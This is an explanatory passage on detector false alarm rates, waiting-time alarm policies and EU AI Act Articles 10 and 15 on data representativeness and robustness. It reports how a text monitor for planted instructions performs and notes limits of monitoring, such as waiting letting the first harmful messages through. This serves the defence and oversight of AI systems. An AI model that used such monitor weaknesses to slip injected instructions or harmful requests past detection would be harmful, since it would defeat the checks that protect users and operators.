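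The average false alarm rate can also be much lower than the rate some users experience. With a 5% limit, Gao's text monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% across all the tasks with planted instructions, but 14.3% on those that used the messaging service Slack.

An operator can wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each message has a 95% chance of raising an alarm if it comes from an attacker and a 5% chance otherwise. After one alarm, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.2%. It rises to 41% after three alarms in a row and 93% after four.

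This calculation assumes that an ordinary user's false alarms are independent, but they aren't for someone who always writes in a language the detector tends to flag as unfamiliar. Waiting also lets the first messages through, so it suits abuse that builds up slowly but not a single request that could do serious harm.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses parts of this problem through legal requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must state what they assume the data represents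 and identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 15* covers the accuracy, robustness and security of high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

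Neither article sets a maximum false positive rate or specifically requires an OOD detector. Article 15 mentions detection for attacks but not for accidental shifts, and representative data can't cover attacks invented after the data was collected.

These duties don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and the first was delayed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

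Systems on the market before the new dates generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A change in inputs is not a design change, so a hiring system sold in 2027 could screen very different applicants in 2029 without coming under either article.
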